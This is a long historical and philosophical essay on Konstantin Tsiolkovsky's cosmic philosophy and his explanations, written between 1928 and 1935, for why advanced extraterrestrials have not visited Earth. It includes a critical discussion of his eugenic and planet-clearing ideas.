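# Tsiolkovsky on why no visitors come from an inhabited cosmos

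## Tsiolkovsky's cosmic philosophy and the texts that contain the argument

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a Russian schoolteacher, largely self-taught and almost deaf, who worked out the basic mathematics of spaceflight. He lived in provincial towns, from 1892 in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin* dates his first work on space travel to 1878. In 1903 he published the paper that later made his name, which showed that a liquid-fuelled rocket could leave the Earth. The equation named after him, Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), calculates a rocket's gain in speed from its exhaust speed and the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without. His other projects, which Maksimov surveys in *Основоположник космонавтики* (2007), included metal airships and air-cushion trains. But he wrote far more philosophy than engineering, as the historian Asif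 Siddiqi points out in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'* (2016). Tsiolkovsky called it his cosmic philosophy. It was a doctrine of life, mind and happiness in the universe, and in it he asked why nobody has visited the Earth.

That question is now called the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that advanced extraterrestrials are common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 raised the problem that if others exist and can travel, some of them should have arrived by now.

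The zoo hypothesis, one of the proposed answers, is that extraterrestrials exist but deliberately avoid contact with us. The astronomer John Ball gave it that name in 1973, and later writers have credited Tsiolkovsky with both raising the question and proposing this answer decades earlier.

### Matter that feels

Tsiolkovsky started from monism, the doctrine that everything in the universe is one kind of matter under the same laws. Much of this was ordinary astronomy, since the stars were known to contain the same elements as the Earth. He went much further by adopting panpsychism, the view that all matter has some capacity to feel. He described himself as "not only a materialist, but also a panpsychist", in the translation Klafkowski gives in *Citizen of the Universe* (2017). Little of this was new, and Siddiqi follows the historian Michael Hagemeister in tracing it to Gustav Fechner and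 Ernst Haeckel, German writers whose books Tsiolkovsky owned.

Tsiolkovsky argues most clearly that atoms feel in sixteen propositions that he typed between 1928 and 1930, and that the journal e-flux published in English as *Theorems of Life* (2015). He ranks nature from mammals down through fish, worms, bacteria and plants to chemical compounds, the elements and a hypothetical ether, and asks where feeling stops. He says that each differs from the next only in degree, so there is no point at which feeling stops. He adds that any matter can in principle become part of an animal, and must therefore be alive at its core. Neither argument is strong. Differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind, as when water cools and freezes, and carbon's ability to become part of a brain does not show that it feels anything in a lump of coal.

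Tsiolkovsky did not think that an atom feels much. He warned readers against imagining it as a miniature brain with memory and will, and compared it to a gramophone record that is silent in a stone but plays in an animal, whose brain imposes its joys and pains on the atoms passing through it. By his reckoning, a body replaces its atoms hundreds of times in a lifetime, so the atoms that now feel a person's dread of death will have left the body before that person dies. Memories stay behind because they are held in the structure of the brain. In his view, an atom spends most of its endless existence barely conscious and only occasionally becomes part of a living being, with some of these lives much better than others.

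From this he drew conclusions about death and conduct. He held that time passes only for the living, so an atom does not notice the ages it spends in rock or inside a star, and it experiences its many organic lives as one unbroken life. An atom that is in a happy being today will later be in some other creature, so he reasoned that even the most exalted being has a selfish reason to care about everything that can suffer and to leave no misery in the universe.

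Whether the atom's long life is a good one depends on the bodies available to it, and Tsiolkovsky was confident that nearly all of them are excellent. He believed that "higher beings", who far exceed humans in intelligence and power, live on the older planets, and that they have spread widely and ended painful life where they found it. The Earth's misery then matters little, and in *The Will of the Universe* (1928) he compares it to a single second of agony in an otherwise happy life. The happiness of the cosmos therefore depends on higher beings being willing to intervene. This makes a suffering planet that nobody comes to help a bigger problem for his theory than for the mere belief that life is common.

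The atom is the weak point of this philosophy. In *The Cosmic Philosophy* (1935) Tsiolkovsky granted that each new life comes without any memory of the last, so it is hard to see what makes the series one life, or why a person should take comfort in it. He also taught that atoms evolved endlessly from simpler matter and can break down again, which is hard to reconcile with their immortality. M. N. Belgorodsky, who wrote the foreword to the 1991 reprint *Причина космоса*, observed that Tsiolkovsky tried to avoid this problem by treating a smaller "atom of ether" as immortal instead, but that the same objection applies to it. Tsiolkovsky himself had a doubt about justice. Under his theory, those responsible for wars would enjoy the same bliss after death as Galileo, and at the end of the 1935 essay he admitted that he found this unpleasant.

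### The texts of 1928, 1933 and 1935

The argument about visitors appears in three short works. The earliest is a pamphlet that Tsiolkovsky printed at his own expense in Kaluga in 1928. It joins two essays, *The Will of the Universe* and *Неизвестные разумные силы* (1928), or "Unknown Intelligent Forces". He mentions seeing letters in the clouds from his balcony on the evening of 31 May 1928, so he must have finished the pamphlet after that date.

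The first essay contains the question of the missing visitors and Tsiolkovsky's first answers. The second includes a long extract from a manuscript on ethics that he wrote in 1902. The extract, which the 1991 reprint gives in full, is mainly about invisible beings made of thinner matter who survive from earlier ages of the universe, so it is not evidence that his argument about other planets dates from 1902.

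Five years later he typed *Планеты заселены живыми существами*, a reply of a few pages to educated people who denied life elsewhere because nobody had seen it. The date of its first printing is uncertain. The online Russian edition reproduces the typescript with his corrections and lists no printed source, although the same publisher lists one for the 1935 essay. The work is therefore best treated as a private paper from 1933 that may have had no readers at the time.

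Tsiolkovsky dated *The Cosmic Philosophy* 8 May 1935, a few months before his death. It stayed in the archive of the Academy of Sciences until 1981, when the magazine *Tekhnika–molodezhi* (Technology for Youth) printed it with a preface by the philosopher Nikolai Gavriushin. Siddiqi notes that the magazine edited the text.

These works have several English titles. The Russian word *razumnye* can mean "reasonable" or "intelligent", so the second half of the pamphlet is translated as both "Unknown Reasonable Forces" and "Unknown Intelligent Forces". The second is correct, because Tsiolkovsky meant forces that have minds. The 1933 paper is *Planets are inhabited by living creatures* in the online translation and "The Planets Are Occupied by Living Beings" elsewhere. *Prichina kosmosa*, translated as "The Cause of the Cosmos" or "Reason for Space", is a different work, although the 1991 volume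 of that name also reprints most of the 1928 pamphlet.

### How far to trust the English

Most of the English versions come from a website that Mykola Krasnostup runs from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. He says the project uses modern "translation systems". The translations are rough, and some of the errors change the meaning.

The numbers are the least reliable part of the English translation. Tsiolkovsky believed that the Etheric Island, his name in *Эфирный остров* (1933) for the whole known universe, held about a million galaxies with more than a billion solar systems in each. That makes a million billion, or 10¹⁵, which is the number of inhabited planets in the Russian text of the 1935 essay, *Космическая философия* (2007). The English version has "a million billion billion", which is a billion times too many. His Russian *billion* is also easy to misread. In the 1928 pamphlet it means a trillion,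 since he gives 3²⁷, about 7.6 × 10¹², as seven and a half *billiony*. So when the English version of the 1935 essay gives the Sun "billions of years" still to shine, he probably meant trillions.

One mistranslation in the English version obscures why higher beings in bliss should care about anyone else. Tsiolkovsky's whole reason, in the Russian pamphlet, is that if there is suffering, the atom will not escape it either. The English reads "there will be no avoiding it and no atom". Other errors are only comic. The English turns a madman's straitjacket into a "hot shirt" and says the spirits of former ages are named for their "lovely density", because the Russian edition evidently misprinted *maloi* (low) as *miloi* (lovely).

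The English translation matches the Russian in the key sentences. In 1928 Tsiolkovsky asks why we have noticed no traces of the higher beings' activity. In 1933 he takes up the objection that they would have visited the Earth, and in 1935 he says that they have left a small number of planets without interference.

### Two versions of Tsiolkovsky

Siddiqi cites a count of 68 philosophical works that Tsiolkovsky published during his lifetime, with many more left in manuscript. *Theorems of Life* counts two published works on cosmic philosophy, but that count omits the 1928 pamphlet and is therefore too low. Tsiolkovsky sent a number of his booklets to the writer Maxim Gorky. Hardly anyone responded. Siddiqi found no published comment on them in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s, though the same media freely discussed telepathy and the search for immortality. Yakov Perelman and Nikolai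 Rynin, the leading popularizers of space travel, each wrote a biography of Tsiolkovsky that left out his ideas about happy atoms.

After the Second World War the Soviet state needed a native founder for its space program, and made Tsiolkovsky one of its three heroes, with the rocket designer Sergei Korolev and the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. Officials and journalists stressed that he had been ahead of the Americans and the Germans, and made his lukewarm remarks about the Bolsheviks sound more enthusiastic. A 1959 article put him at the head of the struggle against religion. His ideas about reincarnating atoms did not fit this portrayal, so commentators avoided them. In 1970 Mikhail Tikhonravov, one of the architects of the space program, wrote in a footnote that Tsiolkovsky's reasons for settling space were in "some unpublished manuscripts", though Siddiqi observes that Tsiolkovsky had published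 quite a few of them.

The second version came from admirers of the philosophy. The term "Russian cosmism" began to circulate around 1970, and from the late 1970s writers led by Svetlana Semenova used it for a supposed national tradition of thought about humanity's destiny in space. Its leading figure, in their account, was Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who wanted humankind to resurrect all its dead and settle them among the stars. They presented Tsiolkovsky as Fedorov's heir. Tsiolkovsky never called himself a cosmist, and Siddiqi regards the movement as a later construction, though he accepts that the two men's ideas are similar in places and thinks Tsiolkovsky probably knew of Fedorov's book.

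The story that Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov were friends rests on a doctored sentence in Tsiolkovsky's autobiography. In the version printed in 1939, Tsiolkovsky "met" Fedorov in a Moscow library as a teenager, but in the penciled original he only "noticed" him. Klafkowski still writes that Tsiolkovsky got to know both Fedorov and the critic Dmitri Pisarev in Moscow between 1873 and 1876, although Klafkowski's own dates put Pisarev's death in 1868.

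The charge of suppression comes from this second camp. Belgorodsky opened the 1991 reprint by promising to break a "conspiracy of silence", and Krasnostup's website repeats the phrase. The charge has some basis. Soviet institutions did keep the philosophy out of Tsiolkovsky's public image, and the editors of the 2007 Russian text report that his own lists of works for publication omitted any that might meet with opposition. But other evidence counts against a ban. A Soviet magazine, apparently *Iskatel* in 1961, printed his essay *Живые существа в космосе* ("Living Beings in the Cosmos"). The essay also appeared in a Soviet collection, which the US Air Force translated as *The Path to the Stars* (1966). Gavriushin was lecturing on the philosophy in Kaluga by 1970. Siddiqi cites two histories of Russian philosophy that leave Tsiolkovsky out, and one of them came from an émigré press in Paris,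 where Soviet censors had no control.

Tsiolkovsky's cosmic speculations were neglected before 1935 and sidelined in the decades after the war. Soviet editors could print them under another heading, as in *The Path to the Stars*, which is subtitled "collection of science-fiction works". His admirers have also been selective. Siddiqi complains that few Russian commentators have faced his eugenics, and quotes a piece Tsiolkovsky finished in 1918, in which he argued that the good of every atom requires the extinction of what he called the "lowest races of humanity". He uses the same reasoning in the cosmic essays, where higher beings clear imperfect life from other planets for the atoms' sake.

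## How his premises lead to the question of the missing visitors

Parts of Tsiolkovsky's argument appear in the 1928 pamphlet and several later essays, but he never set it out as a proof. The fullest version is in his *Nauchnaya etika* (2019), the online edition of "Scientific Ethics" (1930). The steps are as follows.

1. Everything in the sky consists of the same matter as the Earth and obeys the same laws. In 1933 Tsiolkovsky lists what planets have in common. They share the substance of their suns, gravity acts on all of them, the large ones have liquids and gases, and almost all have days and seasons. They differ in size, temperature and length of day, but not in kind.
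2. The known universe has about a million billion suns (10¹⁵), each with at least one planet like the Earth.
3. Life starts by itself on many of these planets. *Nauchnaya etika* excludes planets that are too hot, too cold, too small to hold air or on too eccentric an orbit, but still allows one good planet among the dozens around each sun. There, chemical compounds grow more complex in the sunlight until they form bacteria simpler than any now alive. Plants, animals and eventually something like people follow.
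4. Planets are of every age, so the inhabitants of some are far ahead of us.
5. These higher beings can travel between stars. In 1935 Tsiolkovsky compared their journeys between planets to our railway trips from one city to another. He thought a personal visit to another solar system would take thousands of years, but that they live long enough to make it.
6. They unite under elected presidents, first on each planet, then in each solar system, and then in groups of suns and whole galaxies.
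7. They want to end suffering everywhere, because their own atoms may one day belong to any creature that suffers.

If all this is true, somebody should have come to the Earth long ago and put an end to the suffering here.

### Planets, ages and presidents

In Tsiolkovsky's day nobody had seen a planet orbiting another star. In an essay of September 1934 he tried to prove from double stars that such planets exist. Astronomers knew that about a third of suns have a bright companion. He expected these companions to cool into planets, as he believed Jupiter had done, and asked why the other two-thirds should not have smaller companions that were already cold and dark. He was wrong about how planets form, since Jupiter was never a star. He conceded that a sun would have no planets if the gas it formed from hardly rotated, so his figure of one good planet per sun can only be an average.

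His argument from age has two versions, with different results. In 1935 he reasoned that if planets are of all ages, miserable life must be as common as happy life. He called this conclusion "not altogether comforting" and rejected it only because he thought the advanced planets intervene. In 1930 he had argued that young planets are rare anyway. If one child is born every second, he wrote, there is only one infant a second old at any moment, but 3,600 up to an hour old and about 31 million up to a year old. Human history has lasted about 10,000 years, which he took to be one hundred-millionth of the time ahead of us. If planets mature at a steady rate, 10¹⁵ of them would include about ten million with a history as short as ours.

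Intervention reduces that number much further. Tsiolkovsky estimates that higher beings leave about one planet in a trillion to develop alone, if his *billion* again means a trillion. That comes to about a thousand planets in the known universe. He calls these planets nurseries of reason and counts the Earth among them.

The unions of planets have a practical purpose. Stars explode or burn out, and their inhabitants need an unoccupied place to go, so someone has to keep track of conditions around many suns. Tsiolkovsky gives this in *Living Beings in the Cosmos* as the reason why the inhabitants of one solar system should care about its neighbours. The website that carries the English text dates it to 1895, but this cannot be right, because the text discusses protons, a name physicists adopted only around 1920. It is probably the essay Tsiolkovsky published in Kaluga in 1929 under a Russian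 title meaning "The Animal of the Cosmos", since the editors summarize both in nearly the same words.

He saw that the larger unions would be hard to govern, because light would need 200 million years to cross the known universe and orders from its president would always come too late. In *Creatures of higher levels of development than humans*, Tsiolkovsky (1933) replies that time is relative to the creature, and that some medium finer than the ether might carry signals millions or billions of times faster than light. Physicists have since given up the ether, and relativity rules out signals faster than light, so a government of galaxies is impossible in any useful sense. The absence of visitors is still a puzzle without such a government, because only one nearby civilization would need to reach the Earth.

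### Weeding the garden

Many people have imagined wise and powerful beings on other planets, but Tsiolkovsky's are unusual because they painlessly remove any primitive life they find on a planet and settle it with their own kind. In 1928 he compared them to a gardener who weeds a plot and plants useful vegetables. Most planets therefore get a mature population at once, and only a few have to go through what he calls self-generation, the slow evolution of life from a planet's own matter.

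He describes the process in most detail in 1930. The higher beings begin at home, where they look after the less developed creatures and satisfy all their harmless desires, but prevent them from having offspring. They then clear the other planets of their own system, and after that the planets of other suns. Some of these planets have only bacteria and slugs, while on others life has evolved as far as reptiles, and the higher beings end it in both cases. In 1935 he says they can do all this in a few years or even days. Sterilization could not work that fast on long-lived animals, so he must have had a quicker method in mind, but he does not say what.

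He asks whether this is cruel. He answers that animals left alone would go on tearing each other apart for millions of years, and that the life that replaces them is millions of times better. This compares total happiness and suffering, and gives no weight to any claim the animals might have to their own lives or future. His theory of atoms makes this easier to accept, because on that theory nobody is really lost, and the slug's matter goes on to live in something better. A reader who does not believe that atoms have lives will see only the extermination of whole living worlds.

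The gardener analogy also means that Tsiolkovsky has to explain why we exist, as well as why we have not met extraterrestrials. Someone who merely believes in advanced extraterrestrials can say that they are far away or uninterested, or that we have not looked hard enough. By Tsiolkovsky's reasoning, though, they should have replaced all life on Earth when it had only bacteria, and again in the age of reptiles. A visit or a signal could have gone unnoticed, but this replacement clearly did not happen, since the Earth's present inhabitants descend from those bacteria and reptiles.

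He saw this himself. In 1935 he asked why the higher planets do not put an end to our unhappy life and replace it with their own. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, also distinguish the two problems, saying he had to explain why extraterrestrials had not made themselves known and, "more importantly", why they had not interfered with our evolution to raise us to their own level. But "raise" is too kind a word, because the higher beings in these essays replace backward animals rather than educate them.

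Tsiolkovsky also could not explain the missing visitors by saying that the Earth has nothing they want. Most of his higher beings live in artificial dwellings around their suns, where there is far more room and energy than on planets. In *Living Beings in the Cosmos* he even imagines creatures with a sealed skin that need no food or air and live on sunlight alone. Such beings would have no use for our land or water, but they would come because there is suffering here, and distance or hardship would have to be very great to excuse their absence.

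### The question of 1928 and the objections of 1933

In the 1928 pamphlet, the question comes directly after the passage on the unions. Tsiolkovsky writes that most higher beings are adapted to life in space, but that some must be able to bring order to the planets, by which he means removing all suffering. He reasons that an organization that powerful should be able to reach any planet, including the Earth, and then asks, "Why have we not noticed any traces of its activity so far?"

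Here Tsiolkovsky asks the question as his own. It covers more than visits, since an organization that ended suffering on Earth would leave traces even if nobody saw it at work.

In 1933 Tsiolkovsky is answering sceptics about life elsewhere, and the question comes from them. He remarks that Europeans were long just as sure that there was no America. Towards the end he takes up two objections, both of which he attributes to other people. The first, introduced with *nam govoryat* ("we are told"), is that if such beings existed, "they would have visited the Earth". He replies that the time has not yet come. The second, introduced with *nam yeshchyo vozrazhayut* ("they also object to us"), is that such beings would at least have sent us some sign. He replies that our instruments are too weak and that the news might do harm.

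So by his own account, people in 1933 were already citing the lack of visitors as a reason to believe that nobody is there. He does not say who made this argument, and he may have combined objections he had heard in conversation. The 1933 paper also leaves out the gardener. His critics ask only why nobody has visited or contacted us, and his answers do not explain why the Earth escaped weeding.

### Why a million billion planets are not enough

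Tsiolkovsky thought there were so many planets that life must exist beyond Earth. In 1933 he allowed that a sceptic might deny life on 50, 70 or even 90 per cent of the Earth-like planets, but said that nobody could deny it on all of them. Excluding 90 per cent of 10¹⁵ planets would still leave 10¹⁴ with life, or a hundred thousand billion.

The weakness in this argument is that Tsiolkovsky considers denying life on 90 per cent of the planets, but no higher share. The expected number of planets where life begins is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that life begins on any one of them. If that chance is one in ten, the expected number is his 10¹⁴. If it is one in 10¹⁵, the expected number is one. If it is one in 10¹⁶, the expected number is a tenth, and most universes of that size would have no life. A sceptic who thinks that only the Earth has life must deny it on 99.9999999999999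 per cent of the planets. Nothing in astronomy or chemistry excludes that figure, absurd as it looks written out.

The existence of life on Earth is little help in judging how common life is elsewhere, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where life began, whether there are many such planets or only one.

Tsiolkovsky replies that nature is uniform. If life began on the Earth, he asks, why would it not appear under the same conditions on similar planets? Uniformity does rule out the idea that the Earth has some special substance or law of its own. But uniform laws give similar planets only a similar chance of life, and that chance may be tiny. Even if every event follows from earlier ones, as he held in 1928, only exactly the same conditions would guarantee the same result. Two planets can have the same temperature, water and air and still differ in the arrangement of a few molecules,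 which might determine whether life begins.

Tsiolkovsky gives a better reply in 1935, that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere, anything with a chance above zero happens somewhere, so there would be life elsewhere. But it might be so far away that nobody could ever get here, and then there would be no puzzle about missing visitors. He adds in the same essay that without life the energy of the stars would go to waste. This is odd in a passage that mocks the medieval belief that stars shine to please mankind, since he too assumes that they must shine for some purpose.

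Tsiolkovsky did not need to assume that life began 10¹⁴ times. If higher beings settle other worlds, as his own theory holds, life needs to have begun only once, early enough and near enough for the settlers to have reached us by now. This assumption is much weaker than the one he defends, but it could still be false, because life might have begun only on Earth, or elsewhere but too far away for settlers to reach us.

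### What astronomers have confirmed

Tsiolkovsky was right that other stars have planets. NASA's count of confirmed planets around other stars reached 6,000 in September 2025, and surveys suggest that the Milky Way has more planets than stars. The number of Earth-like planets is less certain, because small planets on year-long orbits are hard to detect. His figure of a million billion suns was far too low, since the observable universe has at least 10²² stars. The larger number makes life elsewhere more plausible, but the same objection applies if one assumes a smaller chance of life than before.

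The ages he assumed need more correction, because he gave the Sun trillions of years of life and treated the Earth as newly formed. The universe is 13.8 billion years old and the Earth has existed for about a third of that time, so most planets cannot be incomparably older than ours. But many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, and a head start of even a few million years would be enough for his argument.

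Nobody knows how often life begins. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, David Kipping (2025) calculated odds of more than 10 to 1 that life starts quickly under conditions like the Earth's. He used evidence that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, soon after the Earth formed. The result somewhat supports Tsiolkovsky, but Kipping allows that Earth-like conditions may be rare, and his evidence comes from one planet.

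How often intelligence evolves is just as uncertain. It appeared late on Earth, and some scientists have inferred that it required several very improbable evolutionary steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) question that inference in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life*. They suggest that complex life may have had to wait for environmental changes, such as a buildup of oxygen in the air, and that its evolution was not especially improbable once those changes occurred. If they are right, minds like ours could be common on planets with a similar history. Tsiolkovsky took it for granted that such minds are common, but biologists have only one such history to study.

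## Why higher beings would leave Earth alone

Between 1928 and 1935, Tsiolkovsky gave six explanations for the lack of visitors. He never presented them together, and some contradict each other. In three, higher beings deliberately stay away because contact would harm us, because we have to learn from our own suffering, or because they want what the Earth may one day produce. The other three don't involve a decision to stay away. Visitors may not have arrived yet, our instruments may be too weak to detect signs of them, or their minds may be too far above ours for conversation.

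### Delay, weak instruments and the gap between minds

In the 1933 paper, Tsiolkovsky compares us to the native peoples of Australia and America, who lived there for many thousands of years before Europeans landed. An Australian who concluded in 1500 that Europeans did not exist would have been wrong. The comparison is a fair warning against hasty conclusions, but it does not explain why visitors have not come yet. Europeans came late because they lacked the ships and did not know the land was there, whereas Tsiolkovsky's higher beings have the means to travel and keep track of conditions around many suns.

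Even the slow journeys that Tsiolkovsky allowed for in 1935 do not explain why no visitors have come. The nearest star is about four light years away, so a ship that took 4,000 years to reach it would move at a thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed it could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the Earth is 45 times older than that. Later in the 1933 paper, Tsiolkovsky says the average level of humankind must rise before anyone visits, which would mean the visitors are waiting by choice.

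He also says that our instruments are too weak to pick up signs of life elsewhere. This was reasonable in 1933, when Karl Jansky had only just announced the first detection of radio waves from beyond the solar system. But weak instruments can explain only why we see no distant signs of life, not why no visitors have landed here. His higher beings would also be hard to miss from a distance, because the dwellings around their suns would leave each star dim and its surroundings warm. Astronomers have since looked for such warmth around other stars but have not confirmed a case.

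In 1928 Tsiolkovsky blamed scientists more than their instruments. They had once denied that stones fall from the sky, so they might also have dismissed good reports of visitors. Two years later, in "Scientific Ethics", he weakened this argument by admitting that people have believed falsehoods far more often than they have rejected truths, and that a doubter is less likely to be wrong than a believer.

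The last explanation that doesn't require higher beings to have a policy of leaving us alone is the gap in development. Tsiolkovsky writes that we cannot have a sensible conversation with dogs or monkeys, and that higher beings are just as powerless to communicate with us so far. But a dog knows that people exist, because they feed it, train it and shut it in. The gap would prevent conversation, but it would not keep higher beings away. It would not have stopped the gardener either, because weeding doesn't require communication.

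### Massacres and a one-sided war

In 1928 Tsiolkovsky argued that most people were so ignorant that, if they saw other beings at work on the Earth, they would interpret the sight through their religion, and the result would be "fanaticism with its crimes". In 1933 he thought that even the news of life elsewhere might set off another St Bartholomew's night, the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. He also imagined that people might take the visitors for rivals, attack them and be destroyed, and he thought the visitors could not want such a fight.

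This gives them a good reason to hide but not to do nothing, since they could still end an epidemic without showing themselves. The answer also applies only to the short time that people have existed. For billions of years before that, Earth had no people to panic or start a massacre, and settlers could have replaced the bacteria.

He adds that we do not visit wolves, venomous snakes or gorillas but only kill them, and that perfect beings do not want to treat us like that. This is odd, because three years earlier he had described such beings ending life on planets where it had evolved as far as reptiles. He would no doubt have replied that they do it painlessly, but they would still be exterminating the reptiles.

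### The war of 1914 and the mother's lesson

In 1928, Tsiolkovsky imagined the forces of other worlds stopping the war of 1914. Many people would have escaped suffering and death, but he thought humanity was so crude that only such suffering could give it an aversion to war. He compared us to a drunken brawler whom others have to tie up.

Events briefly seemed to support him. In August 1928 governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of policy, but eleven years later a worse war began. Even if people did learn something from the First World War, the roughly nine million soldiers who died in it did not. Tsiolkovsky could say that their atoms live on, but by his own account those atoms remember nothing, so they cannot learn from the war either. And animals had been suffering for hundreds of millions of years before anyone existed who could draw a lesson from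 it.

In the second half of the pamphlet, Tsiolkovsky puts the same thought more gently. A mother does not let her infant drown, fall off a roof or burn to death, but she does let it bruise or burn itself slightly so that it becomes nimble and careful. He says the cosmos treats humankind the same way, exercising its power through the unions of higher beings. In his account, the Earth has some independence so that it can gain experience, "only not for ruin".

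The image of a mother limits what the higher beings may allow, and it is hard to see how the war falls within that limit. A mother who let one child die to make the others more careful would be a monster. A mother is also present with her children, and Tsiolkovsky introduces her to show that somebody is looking after us, so the image is poor evidence that higher beings would leave Earth alone.

### Late fruits

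In 1935 Tsiolkovsky argued that even in a perfect cosmos some life regresses, and that something has to make up the loss. The advanced planets may be ahead only because they are older, and a younger planet may produce better results. In his view, the higher beings therefore leave a few promising planets alone and wait for those results. Earth is one of these planets, and he says it suffers "but not without reason".

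Tsiolkovsky had expressed this idea ten years before 1935, in his 1925 pamphlet *The Cause of the Cosmos*, where he called human and animal life a necessary "seedbed of renewal". He therefore already had this answer when he asked his question in 1928, but he did not use it then or in his 1933 reply to sceptics. Yet it is the only one of the six answers that explains why higher beings did not clear the Earth of life when it had only bacteria.

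The idea makes some sense, since a cosmos settled by a few perfect species would have little genetic diversity. Plant breeders go back to a crop's wild relatives to recover disease resistance that the cultivated plant has lost. Belgorodsky reads Tsiolkovsky this way and says that the higher beings permit self-generation to maintain genetic diversity.

But it is not clear why perfect life should decline at all. In "Scientific Ethics" Tsiolkovsky says that mature worlds correct every slide towards evil by leaving the worse individuals without offspring. If this works, there is no loss for new stock from the Earth to make up. Otherwise the new stock will decline too, and the higher beings will always need nurseries, which Tsiolkovsky may have accepted.

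The higher beings also have to choose the promising planets before there is much to judge them by, and Tsiolkovsky never says how they could tell which of two worlds of bacteria will produce something extraordinary. The scale is awkward too, because with about a thousand nurseries for a million galaxies, the Earth would probably be the only one in the Milky Way, and its descendants would have to renew a thousand galaxies.

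English-speaking readers may know this answer from Tsiolkovsky's phrase about the "new and wonderful stream of life" that higher beings hope we will develop. Lytkin (1995) quotes it in *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, and Finney and colleagues quote it at greater length, including the claim that this stream will "renew and supplement their already perfected life". These words do not occur in the 1928 pamphlet, in "Scientific Ethics" or in the papers of 1933 and 1935. The nearest Russian wording is in his 1925 pamphlet on monism, where he writes that the Earth's improved stream of life will make up for the losses of races that are regressing, and later speaks of "renewal and replenishment". The English phrase is probably a free translation of those passages.

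### Who pays for the harvest

The 1928 pamphlet uses the images of both the gardener and the mother, but they contradict each other. If suffering is a good way to learn, the higher beings are wrong to prevent it on almost every other planet. If it is bad enough to justify ending all life on a planet, they should have ended life on Earth too. The idea of late fruits removes this contradiction by making the Earth a special case. But it undermines the image of the mother, because she lets her child burn its fingers for its own good, while the higher beings let the Earth suffer largely for the good of others.

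The higher beings are also prepared to end life on Earth. In "Scientific Ethics" Tsiolkovsky says that they try to reduce the number of planets like Earth, watch over the remaining ones and correct their mistakes. If this fails and they foresee nothing but suffering, they painlessly destroy everything alive there, as a writer tears up a manuscript that displeases him.

Tsiolkovsky knew that the beings who suffer had a complaint. In 1935 he answered that their pain is "imperceptible in the ocean of happiness of the whole cosmos". But they still feel it, and the happiness of others does not reduce it, because nobody feels the total. His defence therefore depends on his idea that atoms feel, and that those which suffer here get their reward in other lives, since otherwise some beings suffer while different beings benefit.

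Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1930 that gravity holds atoms to the Earth for billions of years, so their next lives will most probably be here too. The Earth's atoms therefore bear nearly all of its pain, though he expected the planet to become happy long before they left it.

The argument from smallness would also excuse the pain of any other single planet, including the pain of the slugs and reptiles that the higher beings go to such trouble to end. The benefit must therefore decide the matter for Tsiolkovsky. A thousand nurseries add little suffering and may renew everything else, while a million billion of them would add a great deal of suffering and no further benefit. This is consistent if only the total amount of happiness matters. Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov had refused a universal harmony that required the tears of one tortured child, and Tsiolkovsky could only answer that the child's atoms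 will be happy later.

Belgorodsky admired Tsiolkovsky but counted the clearing of planets among his ethical errors. He thought the influence of an age that taught class morality could perhaps explain it. The excuse is weak, because Tsiolkovsky's eugenic piece of 1918 already argued from the good of the atoms, not from the class struggle.

### Letters in the clouds

Another difficulty is that Tsiolkovsky did not believe the higher beings left us entirely alone. In "Unknown Intelligent Forces" he finds it incredible that a power uniting whole galaxies should have no influence on our wretched life. But in another pamphlet of the same year, on self-love, he had written of beings with greater minds than ours: "But where are they? They do not come to our aid." The editors of the 1991 reprint quote this passage in a footnote.

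Tsiolkovsky says in "Scientific Ethics" that he had long believed in higher beings on other planets but had not thought that they meddled in human affairs, at least for the present. By his own account, he changed his mind because of something he saw on the evening of 31 May 1928, which he describes in the pamphlet.

At about eight o'clock Tsiolkovsky went out onto his glazed balcony for some air and looked northwest towards the sunset. The sun was behind clouds, but it was still quite light. Close to the horizon he saw three letters made of cloud, side by side and as regular as print: гАу. They meant nothing to him. After a minute he went in to write down the date and the word, and while inside he thought of reading the letters as Latin, r, A and y. Together they sound like the Russian *rai*, "paradise". He found the word rather trite, "but what can one do". Under it he had seen something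 like a slab or a tomb. He took the whole sight to mean that death ends our torments, as he had argued in his work on monism. When he came back to the balcony, the word had gone.

He ruled out a hallucination because he had never had one in seventy years and neither drank nor smoked. He thought a projector would not have worked in daylight, and smoke from an aeroplane would have looked distorted at his estimated distance of 20 or 30 versts (about as many kilometres). A joker, he reasoned, would have written the word in Russian and would not have put a capital in the middle. He did not consider that people easily see letters and faces in clouds, or that he had found the meaning only by changing the alphabet afterwards.

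He says he witnessed such a thing twice. He tells his readers only that the other occasion, some forty years earlier, was no less astonishing, that he noted it down without an exact date, and that he could not yet reveal what it was. That leaves one event to examine, with one witness. He should not have accepted this event by his own standard, since elsewhere he advises people to check strange phenomena many times, with all their senses and every other means, before accepting them.

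If it did happen as he thought, it is unclear who was responsible. In the first essay of the pamphlet, Tsiolkovsky ascribes such events to his invisible survivors from earlier ages. In the second, he finds it simpler to suppose that beings like ourselves from other planets took part. Only in the second case would the inhabitants of other planets have broken their own rule. It would also have been a strange way to break it, since he had just argued that they keep out of sight for fear of exciting religious fanaticism, and the word "paradise" in the evening sky seems very likely to excite it.

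The later papers have the same problem. In the 1933 paper, Tsiolkovsky explains why we have seen no sign of other beings, but ends by saying that "strange facts" prove they take part in our life. At the end of the 1935 essay, he thinks it quite possible that some beings see our suffering and help. He mentions a man who lived a very good life and told him that dead relatives always came to his aid. When the man experimented to make sure, the help stopped.

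### Quarantine or nursery

Tsiolkovsky does not use the later term "quarantine" in these essays. It partly fits his account, in which nobody settles on the Earth or makes open contact until we are ready. But a quarantine protects those outside from a danger within, whereas his higher beings have nothing to fear from us, and any danger from contact would be to us.

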